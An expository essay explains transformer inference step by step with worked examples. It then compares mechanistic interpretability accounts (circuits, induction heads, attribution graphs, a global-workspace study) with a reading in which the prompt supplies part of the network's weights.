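# What a Transformer Computes During Inference: Competing Interpretations and How They Relate to Mechanistic Accounts

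## What happens in one forward pass, and what there is to interpret

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and returns, for each position, a probability for every fragment that might come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a system for machine translation. A simpler version, the decoder-only transformer, underlies large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. An optimisation procedure adjusts them in small steps, over a huge body of text, so that the network predicts the next fragment well. During inference, which happens after training, the network takes a prompt and produces a continuation without changing its weights.

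The arithmetic of inference is fully known. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote out a complete decoder-only transformer, including the procedures for training it and generating text, in under 50 lines of pseudocode. Anyone with the weights can follow those lines to compute the model's output. Researchers agree on these steps but interpret them in very different ways, as a set of circuits, a network that the prompt partly builds, a learning algorithm, or the updating of beliefs.

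### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly common words and pieces of words such as "ing" or "pre". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI whose published dimensions make it a convenient example, has 50,257 vocabulary entries. The network uses the number to look up a learned vector, the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that depends only on the position $t$:

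$$x_t = W_e[\text{token}_t] + W_p[t]$$

The position vector supplies word order, which would otherwise have little effect on the rest of the computation. In GPT-3, each of these vectors has 12,288 components.

The embedding is the first entry in a running sum. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention module followed by a feed-forward module. Each module takes the current vector at each position, computes an update from it and adds the update back. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before each module to keep its components in a manageable range. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A module can influence later modules only by adding to the stream. After GPT-3's last layer, the stream at each position is the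 original embedding plus the outputs of 192 modules.

### Attention

Attention modules are the only parts of the network that move information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" to show why a language model needs these modules. The next words could be "was too tired", in which case "it" refers to the chicken, or "was too wide", in which case it refers to the road. A useful vector at the position of "it" should therefore draw on both earlier nouns.

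Each attention module contains several heads that work side by side, 96 of them in every layer of GPT-3. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query $q_i$ represents position $i$ in its role as the place that is now gathering information. The key $k_j$ is what the head compares with that query to decide how much position $j$ matters, and the value $v_j$ is what position $j$ then contributes. The comparison is a dot product. A function with the name softmax turns the resulting scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

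$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. If the components of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, GPT-3's 128 components would give typical scores of around 11 in magnitude, and softmax would put almost all the weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would make the gradients very small during training, so they divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

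The sums run only over positions up to $i$. The software imposes this restriction, called the causal mask, by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. What the network computes at position $t$ therefore depends only on the tokens up to $t$. The module then joins the outputs of all its heads end to end, multiplies the resulting vector by another learned matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream.

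### A two-token example

This example uses a single attention head with two-component vectors and a text of two tokens, a context token *c* followed by the last token *x*. The query of *x* is already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Token | Key | Value | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | has no effect on the output at *x* |
| *x* | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (ln 3, 0) |

The query of *x* has a dot product of 0 with the key of *c* and of ln 3 with the key of *x* itself. Exponentiating gives 1 and 3, so the attention weights are 1/4 on *c* and 3/4 on *x*. The output at the last position is

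$$\tfrac14 (0, 4) + \tfrac34 (2, 0) = (1.5,\ 1).$$

If the text had consisted of *x* alone, there would have been only one score, so its weight would have been 1 and the output would have been (2, 0). Including *c* moved the output to (1.5, 1) without changing $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the output at *c* is (0, 4) whatever token comes next.

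### From the last vector to the next token

After attention comes the feed-forward module, which many authors call the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). It works on each position separately and uses the same weights at every position:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector, from 12,288 components to 49,152 in GPT-3. The maximum sets negative components to zero, and the second matrix returns the vector to its original width. GPT models use a smoother function in place of the maximum, but it serves the same purpose. Without a nonlinear step between them, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

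After the last layer adds its output to the stream, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a final softmax turns the logits into a probability distribution over the next token. The forward pass ends there, and a separate sampling step picks a token from the distribution.

To generate text, the program repeats the forward pass for each new token. The newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the sampler picks "all", the program appends it to the text and runs the network again, and the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The sampler can adjust these probabilities using a temperature setting, $\tau$, by raising each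 one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau = 1$ it samples from the model's original distribution, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it gets closer to always choosing the most probable token.

As written, this loop recomputes the entire text for every new token, which the causal mask makes unnecessary. As Phuong and Hutter note, with this mask an attention output up to position $t$ depends only on inputs up to $t$, so appending a token doesn't change any earlier key or value. Software can therefore store them in a *key-value cache* and compute only the new position. For GPT-3, the cache grows by about 2.4 million numbers with each token (96 layers × 96 heads × 256 numbers). Rounding aside, the cache doesn't change the output. In the example above, once the network has processed *c*, the head uses only the key and value from *c*, (0, 1) and (0, 4).

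### What changes and what does not

The trained weights are the same in every pass. Phuong and Hutter's generation procedure takes them as an input and does not modify them. The activations change from one prompt to the next. These are all the numbers the network computes during the pass, including the queries, keys and values, the attention weights, and the contents of the residual stream.

Examples in a prompt can improve a language model's performance on a task, even though its trained weights do not change. This improvement is called *in-context learning*. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that contains two multiple-choice questions about computer science with their answers, followed by a third question without one. The definition concerns only performance, and whether anything inside the network deserves the name "learning" is disputed.

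### One computation, several descriptions

Nobody disputes that the head in the example outputs (1.5, 1). But the same result also equals

$$(2, 0) + \tfrac14\big[(0, 4) - (2, 0)\big].$$

The calculation starts from the value of *x* and moves a quarter of the way towards the value of *c*. It looks like a lookup that blends two stored items when written as a weighted sum, and like the revision of a first guess in light of evidence when written as a starting point plus a correction. Both forms give the same numbers, so the numbers don't favour either interpretation. Disagreements about real transformers are similar, but involve billions of weights instead of a handful.

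In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) accept the standard matrix description and offer no alternative mathematics. They redescribe the architecture as groups of very simple neural networks in which the outputs of some networks set the weights of others. They claim this brings out a relation among the parts that the matrix formulas do not make explicit. Elhage and colleagues had defended their own rewriting on similar grounds, because among the many equivalent representations of a computation, the easiest for a human to understand is probably not the fastest to run on a computer. That seems right, and it also means that equivalence alone is no reason to prefer one rewriting to another.

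Interpretations of the transformer differ partly because people are answering different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be studied at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The *computational* level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr used the example of a cash register, which does arithmetic at the computational level, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. One register might add in decimal and another in binary, and two that use the same method might be built from gears or chips. For a language model,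 Ku and colleagues place next-token prediction at the computational level and the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. Even claims at the computational level can be tested. They recount a prediction, derived from the training objective alone, that models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, as predicted. Since some interpretations of the transformer are at different levels, some of them may not compete.

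### Identities of the architecture and claims about what a network has learned

Readings also differ in what would make them true. An *architecture-level identity* is a redescription that follows from the transformer's equations, and so it holds for any weights whatever. Elhage and colleagues give a simple case. The standard description has a module join the head outputs end to end and multiply the result by $W_O$. Cut $W_O$ into one block per head, and for two heads the rules of matrix multiplication give

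$$[r_1, r_2]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} \\ W_O^{2} \end{bmatrix} = r_1 W_O^{1} + r_2 W_O^{2}.$$

So we can equally say that each head works independently and adds its own output to the residual stream. No experiment could refute this, and it is as true of a network with random weights as of GPT-3.

A *learned-computation claim* describes what a particular trained network has learned to do, and it could be false of another network with the same architecture. For example, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small trained transformers that contained only attention layers. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that the same token will follow again. The transformer's equations do not require this behavior. The heads appeared only in models with at least two attention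 layers, and one would not expect to find them in a two-layer model with random weights. Supporting a learned-computation claim therefore requires examining the inside of a trained model.

An identity and a claim about learning are easy to confuse because both can attach to the same formula. A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so it is equivalent to a fixed table that scores each possible next token given the current one. This equivalence is an identity because it holds for any weights. The claim that training makes the table approximate how often one token follows another in real text, so that "Obama" scores highly after "Barack", is about learning. Giunti and Garavaglia's redescription is also an identity. They establish it by construction, module by module, and they could count the numbers that a prompt generates inside GPT-3 from its published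 dimensions, without inspecting the trained model. Because their argument does not depend on what the weights are, it is completely general, but it also cannot be used to determine what GPT-3 has learned.

### Functional equivalence

Giunti and Garavaglia call their description "functionally equivalent" to the standard one, a phrase that recurs throughout this literature. Two procedures are functionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input, even if their intermediate steps differ. Suppose two programs each add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The first keeps a running total and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The second computes $n(n+1)/2$. Both return 5,050 for *n* = 100, and they agree for every other *n*. But for *n* = 100, the first program performs 100 additions and holds 4,950, the sum up to 99, before the last one. The second computes 10,100 and halves it,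 without ever producing 4,950.

Somebody who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell these programs apart, except perhaps by how long they take, but it's easy for somebody who can change their internal state as they run. Adding 1 to the running total halfway through changes the answer to 5,051, whereas the program that uses the formula has no running total to change.

The term therefore covers relations of different strength. Giunti and Garavaglia match each module of the transformer with a system of small networks that performs the same operations in the same role, so their two descriptions agree at the intermediate steps as well as at the end. A finding that a transformer's predictions match those of some learning algorithm is much weaker. It covers only the prompts the experimenters tried, whereas functional equivalence in the strict sense requires a proof for all inputs. Even with such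 a proof, the network and the algorithm might reach the same outputs by different steps, as the formula and the running total do.

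## The mechanistic account: features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study trained networks with the same test that distinguished the two adding programs. They take a network apart, propose a job for each part, and then alter the parts to see whether the output changes as predicted. On this view, we can find out what a transformer computes in much the same way as we find out how a heart pumps.

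### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" for a set of components whose operations, organised in a particular way, produce a phenomenon. A heart's components include chambers, which contract, and valves, which open and close. They are organised so that each valve lets blood through in only one direction. Someone who knew only that the heart's purpose is to circulate blood would not know its mechanism.

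*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that AI systems have become so complex that researchers need the methods of the life sciences to study them. Engineers decide how many layers a network has, but training gives groups of neurons specialised roles that no engineer chose. To find those roles, researchers break a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition) and assign each one to a part of the network (localisation). Where they can, they also rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

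Chris Olah and colleagues' main example of a circuit is a curve detector they found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe it. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for short lines, and these combine with early curve detectors to form the later curve detectors. To check that the neurons had not merely learned to respond to a handful of curved objects, the team tested them on synthetic curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. One of the researchers then set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as InceptionV1 did. That would have been unlikely if the team had misunderstood the circuit.

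Kästner and Crook also describe a failure that made sense only after researchers had looked inside the model. CLIP, which matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. The label caused the mistake, but that doesn't explain why it influenced the classification more than the apple did. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures and to written words, and given those neurons, the mistake was easy to predict.

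### Four conditions on an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, so not every analysis of a network's internals qualifies.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the network that returns the probability distribution, not the sampler, tools or other software around it. An *ontic* explanation mentions only entities that really exist in the network. The explanation that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen gives a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a hot metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart, whereas the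 law "All metals expand when heated" is true of the rod but leaves out this mechanism. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines a *falsifiable* explanation as one that yields predictions a test could contradict.

The conditions rest on a standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation meets it to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the network's outputs, which is all that functional equivalence requires, is not enough. The ontic condition is the hardest to check because, as they concede, no clear test establishes that a feature inside a network is real.

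Many people use "mechanistic" more loosely than philosophers do. Saphra and Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguished four uses. The narrower technical use requires a causal claim about how a model works, and the broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural and refer either to a particular community of researchers, many of whom came to the subject through AI safety, or to interpretability research as a whole. A paper can therefore be called mechanistic without identifying a mechanism in the philosophers' sense.

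### Features

A natural guess is that the components are neurons, the individual entries in a feed-forward module's hidden vector. The trouble is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but only a few features are active at any moment, so they seldom interfere badly. An activation vector $x$ is then approximately

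$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant vector, and nearly all of the strengths are zero.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network used to look for these directions. It is trained to reconstruct the language model's activations while keeping few features active. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

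A feature's label is weak evidence of what the feature represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a text's being in French. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it. Third, it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property, for example by inserting the pattern while the network processes English text so that it treats the text as French. A classifier that detects French from the activations establishes only the first criterion, because testing the other two requires an intervention.

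### Two circuits inside an attention head

Features are the variables, and circuits are the connected parts that compute with them. The decomposition of attention that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 is still the clearest place to see a circuit. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formula for a head gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O^{h}),$$

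where $W_O^h$ is the block of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$. The four matrices only ever act in two pairs. $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ determines where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key or QK circuit. $W_V W_O^h$ determines what the head adds to the residual stream once it attends somewhere, and this is the output-value or OV circuit.

The split follows from the architecture, and it becomes informative when applied to a trained model. In a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward modules, both circuits can be written as tables over the vocabulary. One gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other gives the effect of attending to any token on the logit of every next token. By the measure Elhage and colleagues used, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability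 of that same token coming next.

The tables also explain some odd errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it adds doesn't depend on which word it attends from. So it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights, and it is hard to see how anyone would have predicted them from knowing only that the model predicts text well.

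"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claims only a limited understanding of the one-layer, attention-only models it analyzes. Their algorithm is no longer a mystery, but each model is too large for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table covering every pair of tokens has some 2.5 billion entries.

### An induction head, step by step

Induction heads need a second attention layer because they use the output of a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text is "Dursley and Mrs D", the tokeniser has split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model must predict the token after the second "D".

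A head in the first layer attends from each position to the previous position and adds information about the token there to the stream. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from this stream, so the key at each position reflects the *preceding* token. The query at the last position reflects the current token, "D".

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does the key match the query "D"? |
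|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | start of text | no |
| 2 | urs | preceded by "D" | yes |
| 3 | ley | preceded by "urs" | no |
| 4 | and | preceded by "ley" | no |
| 5 | Mrs | preceded by "and" | no |
| 6 | D | preceded by "Mrs" | no |

If the matching position scores 4 and the other five positions score 0, softmax puts $e^4/(e^4+5) \approx 0.92$ of the attention on position 2. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "urs". After "urs" is appended to the text, the same steps raise the logit of "ley". When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head mostly attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

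Elhage and colleagues tested this learned-computation claim in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The statistics of English could not help here, yet the heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the weights. If the account is correct, the induction heads' QK circuits should match identical tokens and their OV circuits should copy. They computed a summary statistic for each property, and all of the induction heads scored at the extreme end of both scales.

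### Activation patching

The standard way to test a proposed circuit is *activation patching*, which means running the network on one input but replacing a chosen internal value with the value it had on another input. For the induction head, the second input could be "Pursley and Mrs D", which the tokeniser might split so that "P" takes the place of the first "D".

If we replace the vector that the previous-token head adds at position 2 in the "D" text with the one it adds there in the "P" text, the key at position 2 should no longer match, and "urs" should lose its advantage, even though "D" followed by "urs" is still in the prompt. The reverse patch is a more striking test, because the model should then favour "urs" after "D" even though the two never appear together in the "P" text.

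Researchers usually report how much of the original behaviour a patch restores. Suppose the logit of "urs" is 9 on the "D" text and 3 on the "P" text, and the patch raises the 3 to 8. The patch then restores (8 − 3)/(9 − 3), or about 83%, of the difference. A low percentage is harder to interpret, because another head may take over the same job. Patching also tests only the components that researchers choose to patch, which is a serious limitation in a model with thousands of heads and millions of candidate features.

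### Attribution graphs: addition and rhyme

*Attribution graphs* are an attempt to find the candidates automatically. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a *replacement model*, which replaces the feed-forward modules with a large set of sparse features that reproduce the modules' outputs as closely as possible. For a given prompt, they then fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values in the original model, so that each feature affects later ones linearly. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is then the strength of *s* multiplied by a fixed weight. The graph shows the strongest of these influences, from the input tokens to the output logits, and "error nodes" represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Finally, the researchers test in the original model whether suppressing or adding a feature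 has the effect that the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model is given "36+59=", the graph shows two parallel paths. One uses the approximate size of the numbers to narrow the answer to a range of roughly 88 to 97. The other uses only the final digits, with features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to "a sum ending in 5". Together they give the model's answer, 95, which is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

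When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Both methods give 95, so testing the model on sums like this one would not show which it used. Its explanation resembles the explanations of arithmetic in the training text and probably comes from them. A model's account of its own working is therefore weak evidence about its forward pass. This conclusion depends on the graph being right, but interventions support the graph and not the model's explanation.

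Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to deal with the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". It seems fair to call this planning, at least in the limited sense that a representation of the last word shapes the words that come before it.

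### A mechanism in borrowed terms

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the same laboratory's next large study, also reports planned rhymes. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the couplet with "the coming fight". Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" in the model's activations at the start of the second line. When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the couplet ended in "morning light". The earlier finding was therefore reproduced with a different technique and a newer model, though not yet by a different laboratory.

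The technique is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each component of one vector changes when each component of another changes slightly. For every layer $\ell$, the researchers computed how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

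Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to produce the word. Each word in the vocabulary gets a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the set of activations that a few of these directions, typically up to 25, can form together.

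They then swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation alone. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping in "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number, and not that the direction for "ant" simply contains some "6".

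Another experiment built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside J-space and a remainder outside it. The part inside held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering J-space later in the computation.

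Some tasks hardly depended on J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo, not Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The findings so far are ordinary mechanistic ones about vectors, swaps and outputs, but the paper's title takes its terms from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace from which the rest can read. Anthropic says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that much of the work was inspired by the neuronal version of this theory, which Stanislas Dehaene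 and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the study's researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to those exchanges.

Gurnee and colleagues tested two predictions of the borrowed theory. The first is that many processes should be able to use the same item in the workspace, so they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 different questions. The answers changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked well for countries and poorly for number words. The second prediction is that an ambiguous input should shift abruptly towards one interpretation as it enters the workspace. When the researchers blended the embeddings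 of two countries, activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled near one country or the other.

The vocabulary also implies more than the experiments show. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and that the sharing happens within one forward pass, without the recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain. They take no position on subjective experience. The word "automatic", which they use for tasks the model can still do after J-space is removed, raises a subtler problem. They note that one could treat this independence as the definition of automatic processing in a language model. If so, the finding that automatic tasks don't need the workspace would be true by definition. The results of the swaps would stand even if neuroscientists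 abandoned the theory, so it is better to judge the two separately.

### Limits and replies

Most of any large model remains unexplained. Elhage and colleagues left out the feed-forward modules, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Defenders can reply that biologists also study one organ at a time, and that an explanation of induction heads can be true even if the rest of the model is unexplained. This is a good defence of individual findings, but it doesn't support the claim that circuits of this kind make up everything a transformer does, because researchers have published the cases that came out clearly.

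A second worry applies mainly to attribution graphs, which directly describe the replacement model rather than the original. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, their best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Error nodes and fixed attention weights make the replacement match the original on any one prompt, but the graph then takes the attention pattern as given and doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. For an induction head, that is most of what needs explaining. Defenders can reply that the decisive tests take place in the original model. If suppressing a feature there changes the output as the graph predicts, the replacement has served as a source of hypotheses, and its imperfections matter less.

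Features are the most contested part of this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways sparse autoencoders go wrong. Some features never activate, and others duplicate one another. A general feature may fail to fire where a more specific one has absorbed its role, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method assumes features are sparse and linear, so finding such features is poor evidence for the assumption. They don't regard this as fatal, because all scientific observation relies on some theory. Interventions provide a partial check, since changing a direction that corresponds to nothing in the network should have no specific effect. But several different sets of directions might pass that test, as might more than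 one circuit.

Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" orientation, in which researchers aim for complete mechanistic understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, in which they judge methods by their usefulness on particular safety tasks. They list the relation between interpretation and truth among the open problems. The ambitious orientation also requires that people can understand the concepts inside a network, at least with help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption *explanatory optimism* and consider it necessary for the field's success, but they offer no argument that it is true.

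## The prompt as the source of the network's weights

An attribution graph traces features through a head's attention pattern, which it holds fixed. Giunti and Garavaglia start from that fixed part. They treat the keys and values that a head computes from the prompt as weights, on a par with those learned in training. On this reading, part of the network that processes a prompt is computed from the prompt itself.

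They published the technical reconstruction in August 2026. In November, *The Transformer Paradigm* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) argued that the reconstruction reveals a new principle of inference. It claims that a language model first adapts what it has learned to the prompt, and only then applies it. The paper rejects the view that a model at inference only reproduces statistical regularities from its training text, which critics of language models summed up in the phrase "stochastic parrots".

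### Concepts that transform concepts

Giunti and Garavaglia describe the transformer as a system that uses concepts to transform concepts. The concepts being transformed are the token vectors, from the embeddings to the last layer. The concepts that transform them are operations with parameters, such as multiplying by a matrix or adding a vector. In a *static* transformation, training has fixed the parameters, such as $W_Q$ or a bias vector. In a *dynamic* transformation, the network computes the parameters from the prompt during the forward pass.

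Their reading of matrix multiplication explains the choice of words. They take each component $u_i$ of a token vector as the extent to which the token has feature $i$, and each row $r_i(M)$ of a matrix as a representation of that feature. The product is then

$$uM = \sum_i u_i\, r_i(M).$$

If $u = (3,\ 0.1)$ and the rows of $M$ are $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 5, 0)$, then $uM = (3,\ 0.5,\ 6)$. Each row of $M$ describes one feature. The multiplication scales each description by its feature's value and adds the results, so features with high values tend to dominate.

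This is a very weak definition of "concept". Any transformation with a matrix or vector of parameters qualifies, so a single bias vector is a concept. Giunti and Garavaglia say that features need not be interpretable in human terms or stay the same from one layer to the next. They also don't require a vector to carry information about anything, which was the first of Harding's three criteria for representation. They assign each component of a vector its own feature, whereas under the superposition hypothesis features lie along overlapping directions that span multiple components. The mathematics is unchanged if "vector" and "transformation" replace "concept" throughout, so it does not support the suggestion of understanding that the word "concept" carries.

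### Three types of small network

The August reconstruction breaks the transformer into three types of simple neural network, each with an input layer and an output layer.

| Type | What it does to a vector $u$ | Example with trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear | connects every input unit to every output unit, giving $uM$ | $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ |
| One-to-one additive | adds $v_i$ to component $i$ | the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the feed-forward module |
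| One-to-one multiplicative | multiplies component $i$ by $v_i$ | the scaling vector in layer normalisation |

For a prompt of *n* tokens, each such operation becomes *n* parallel copies of the same small network, one per token. The softmax, the nonlinear step in the feed-forward module and the normalisation itself fit none of the three types. Giunti and Garavaglia treat them as units that modify signals passing from one group of networks to the next. Concatenating the heads' outputs only regroups connections.

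Usually the output of one network becomes the input of the next. Giunti and Garavaglia add a second kind of link, the *output-weight interconnection*, in which the output of one network sets the weights of another. They find this second kind of link at four places in every transformer layer.

Two of the places are inside each attention head. The network for $W_V$ computes a value for each token, and these values become the weights of a dense network that takes the attention weights as input. The network for $W_K$ computes a key for each token, and the transposed keys become the weights of a dense network that takes the query as input. The other two places are the residual additions. Giunti and Garavaglia count the attention module's output as the weights of an additive network through which the residual stream passes, and they count the feed-forward module's output in the same way.

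Tokens affect one another only through keys and values, since a residual addition combines two vectors that belong to the same token. Giunti and Garavaglia call the processing in an attention head Sequence-level Interactive Dynamic Parallel Processing (SIDPP). "Interactive" refers to the influence between tokens, and "dynamic" refers to the parameters that come from the prompt.

### The two-token head as a network

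The two-token example from the first section makes this concrete. Put the keys of its two tokens, *c* and *x*, side by side as columns and stack their values as rows:

$$K^{\top} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The query of *x*, (ln 3, 0), enters the network whose weights are $K^{\top}$ and comes out as the scores (0, ln 3). Softmax turns the scores into (1/4, 3/4). This pair enters the network whose weights are $V$:

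$$\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac34\right)\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = (1.5,\ 1)$$

That is the same output as before. For this prompt, the head is a network with two layers of weights and a softmax between them, the same shape as a feed-forward module. Each of GPT-3's feed-forward modules has 49,152 hidden units with the same weights for every prompt, whereas a head has one hidden unit for each token so far, and their weights come from those tokens. If *c* had the value (4, 0) instead, the first row of $V$ would be (4, 0) and the same attention weights would give (2.5, 0), with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ unchanged.

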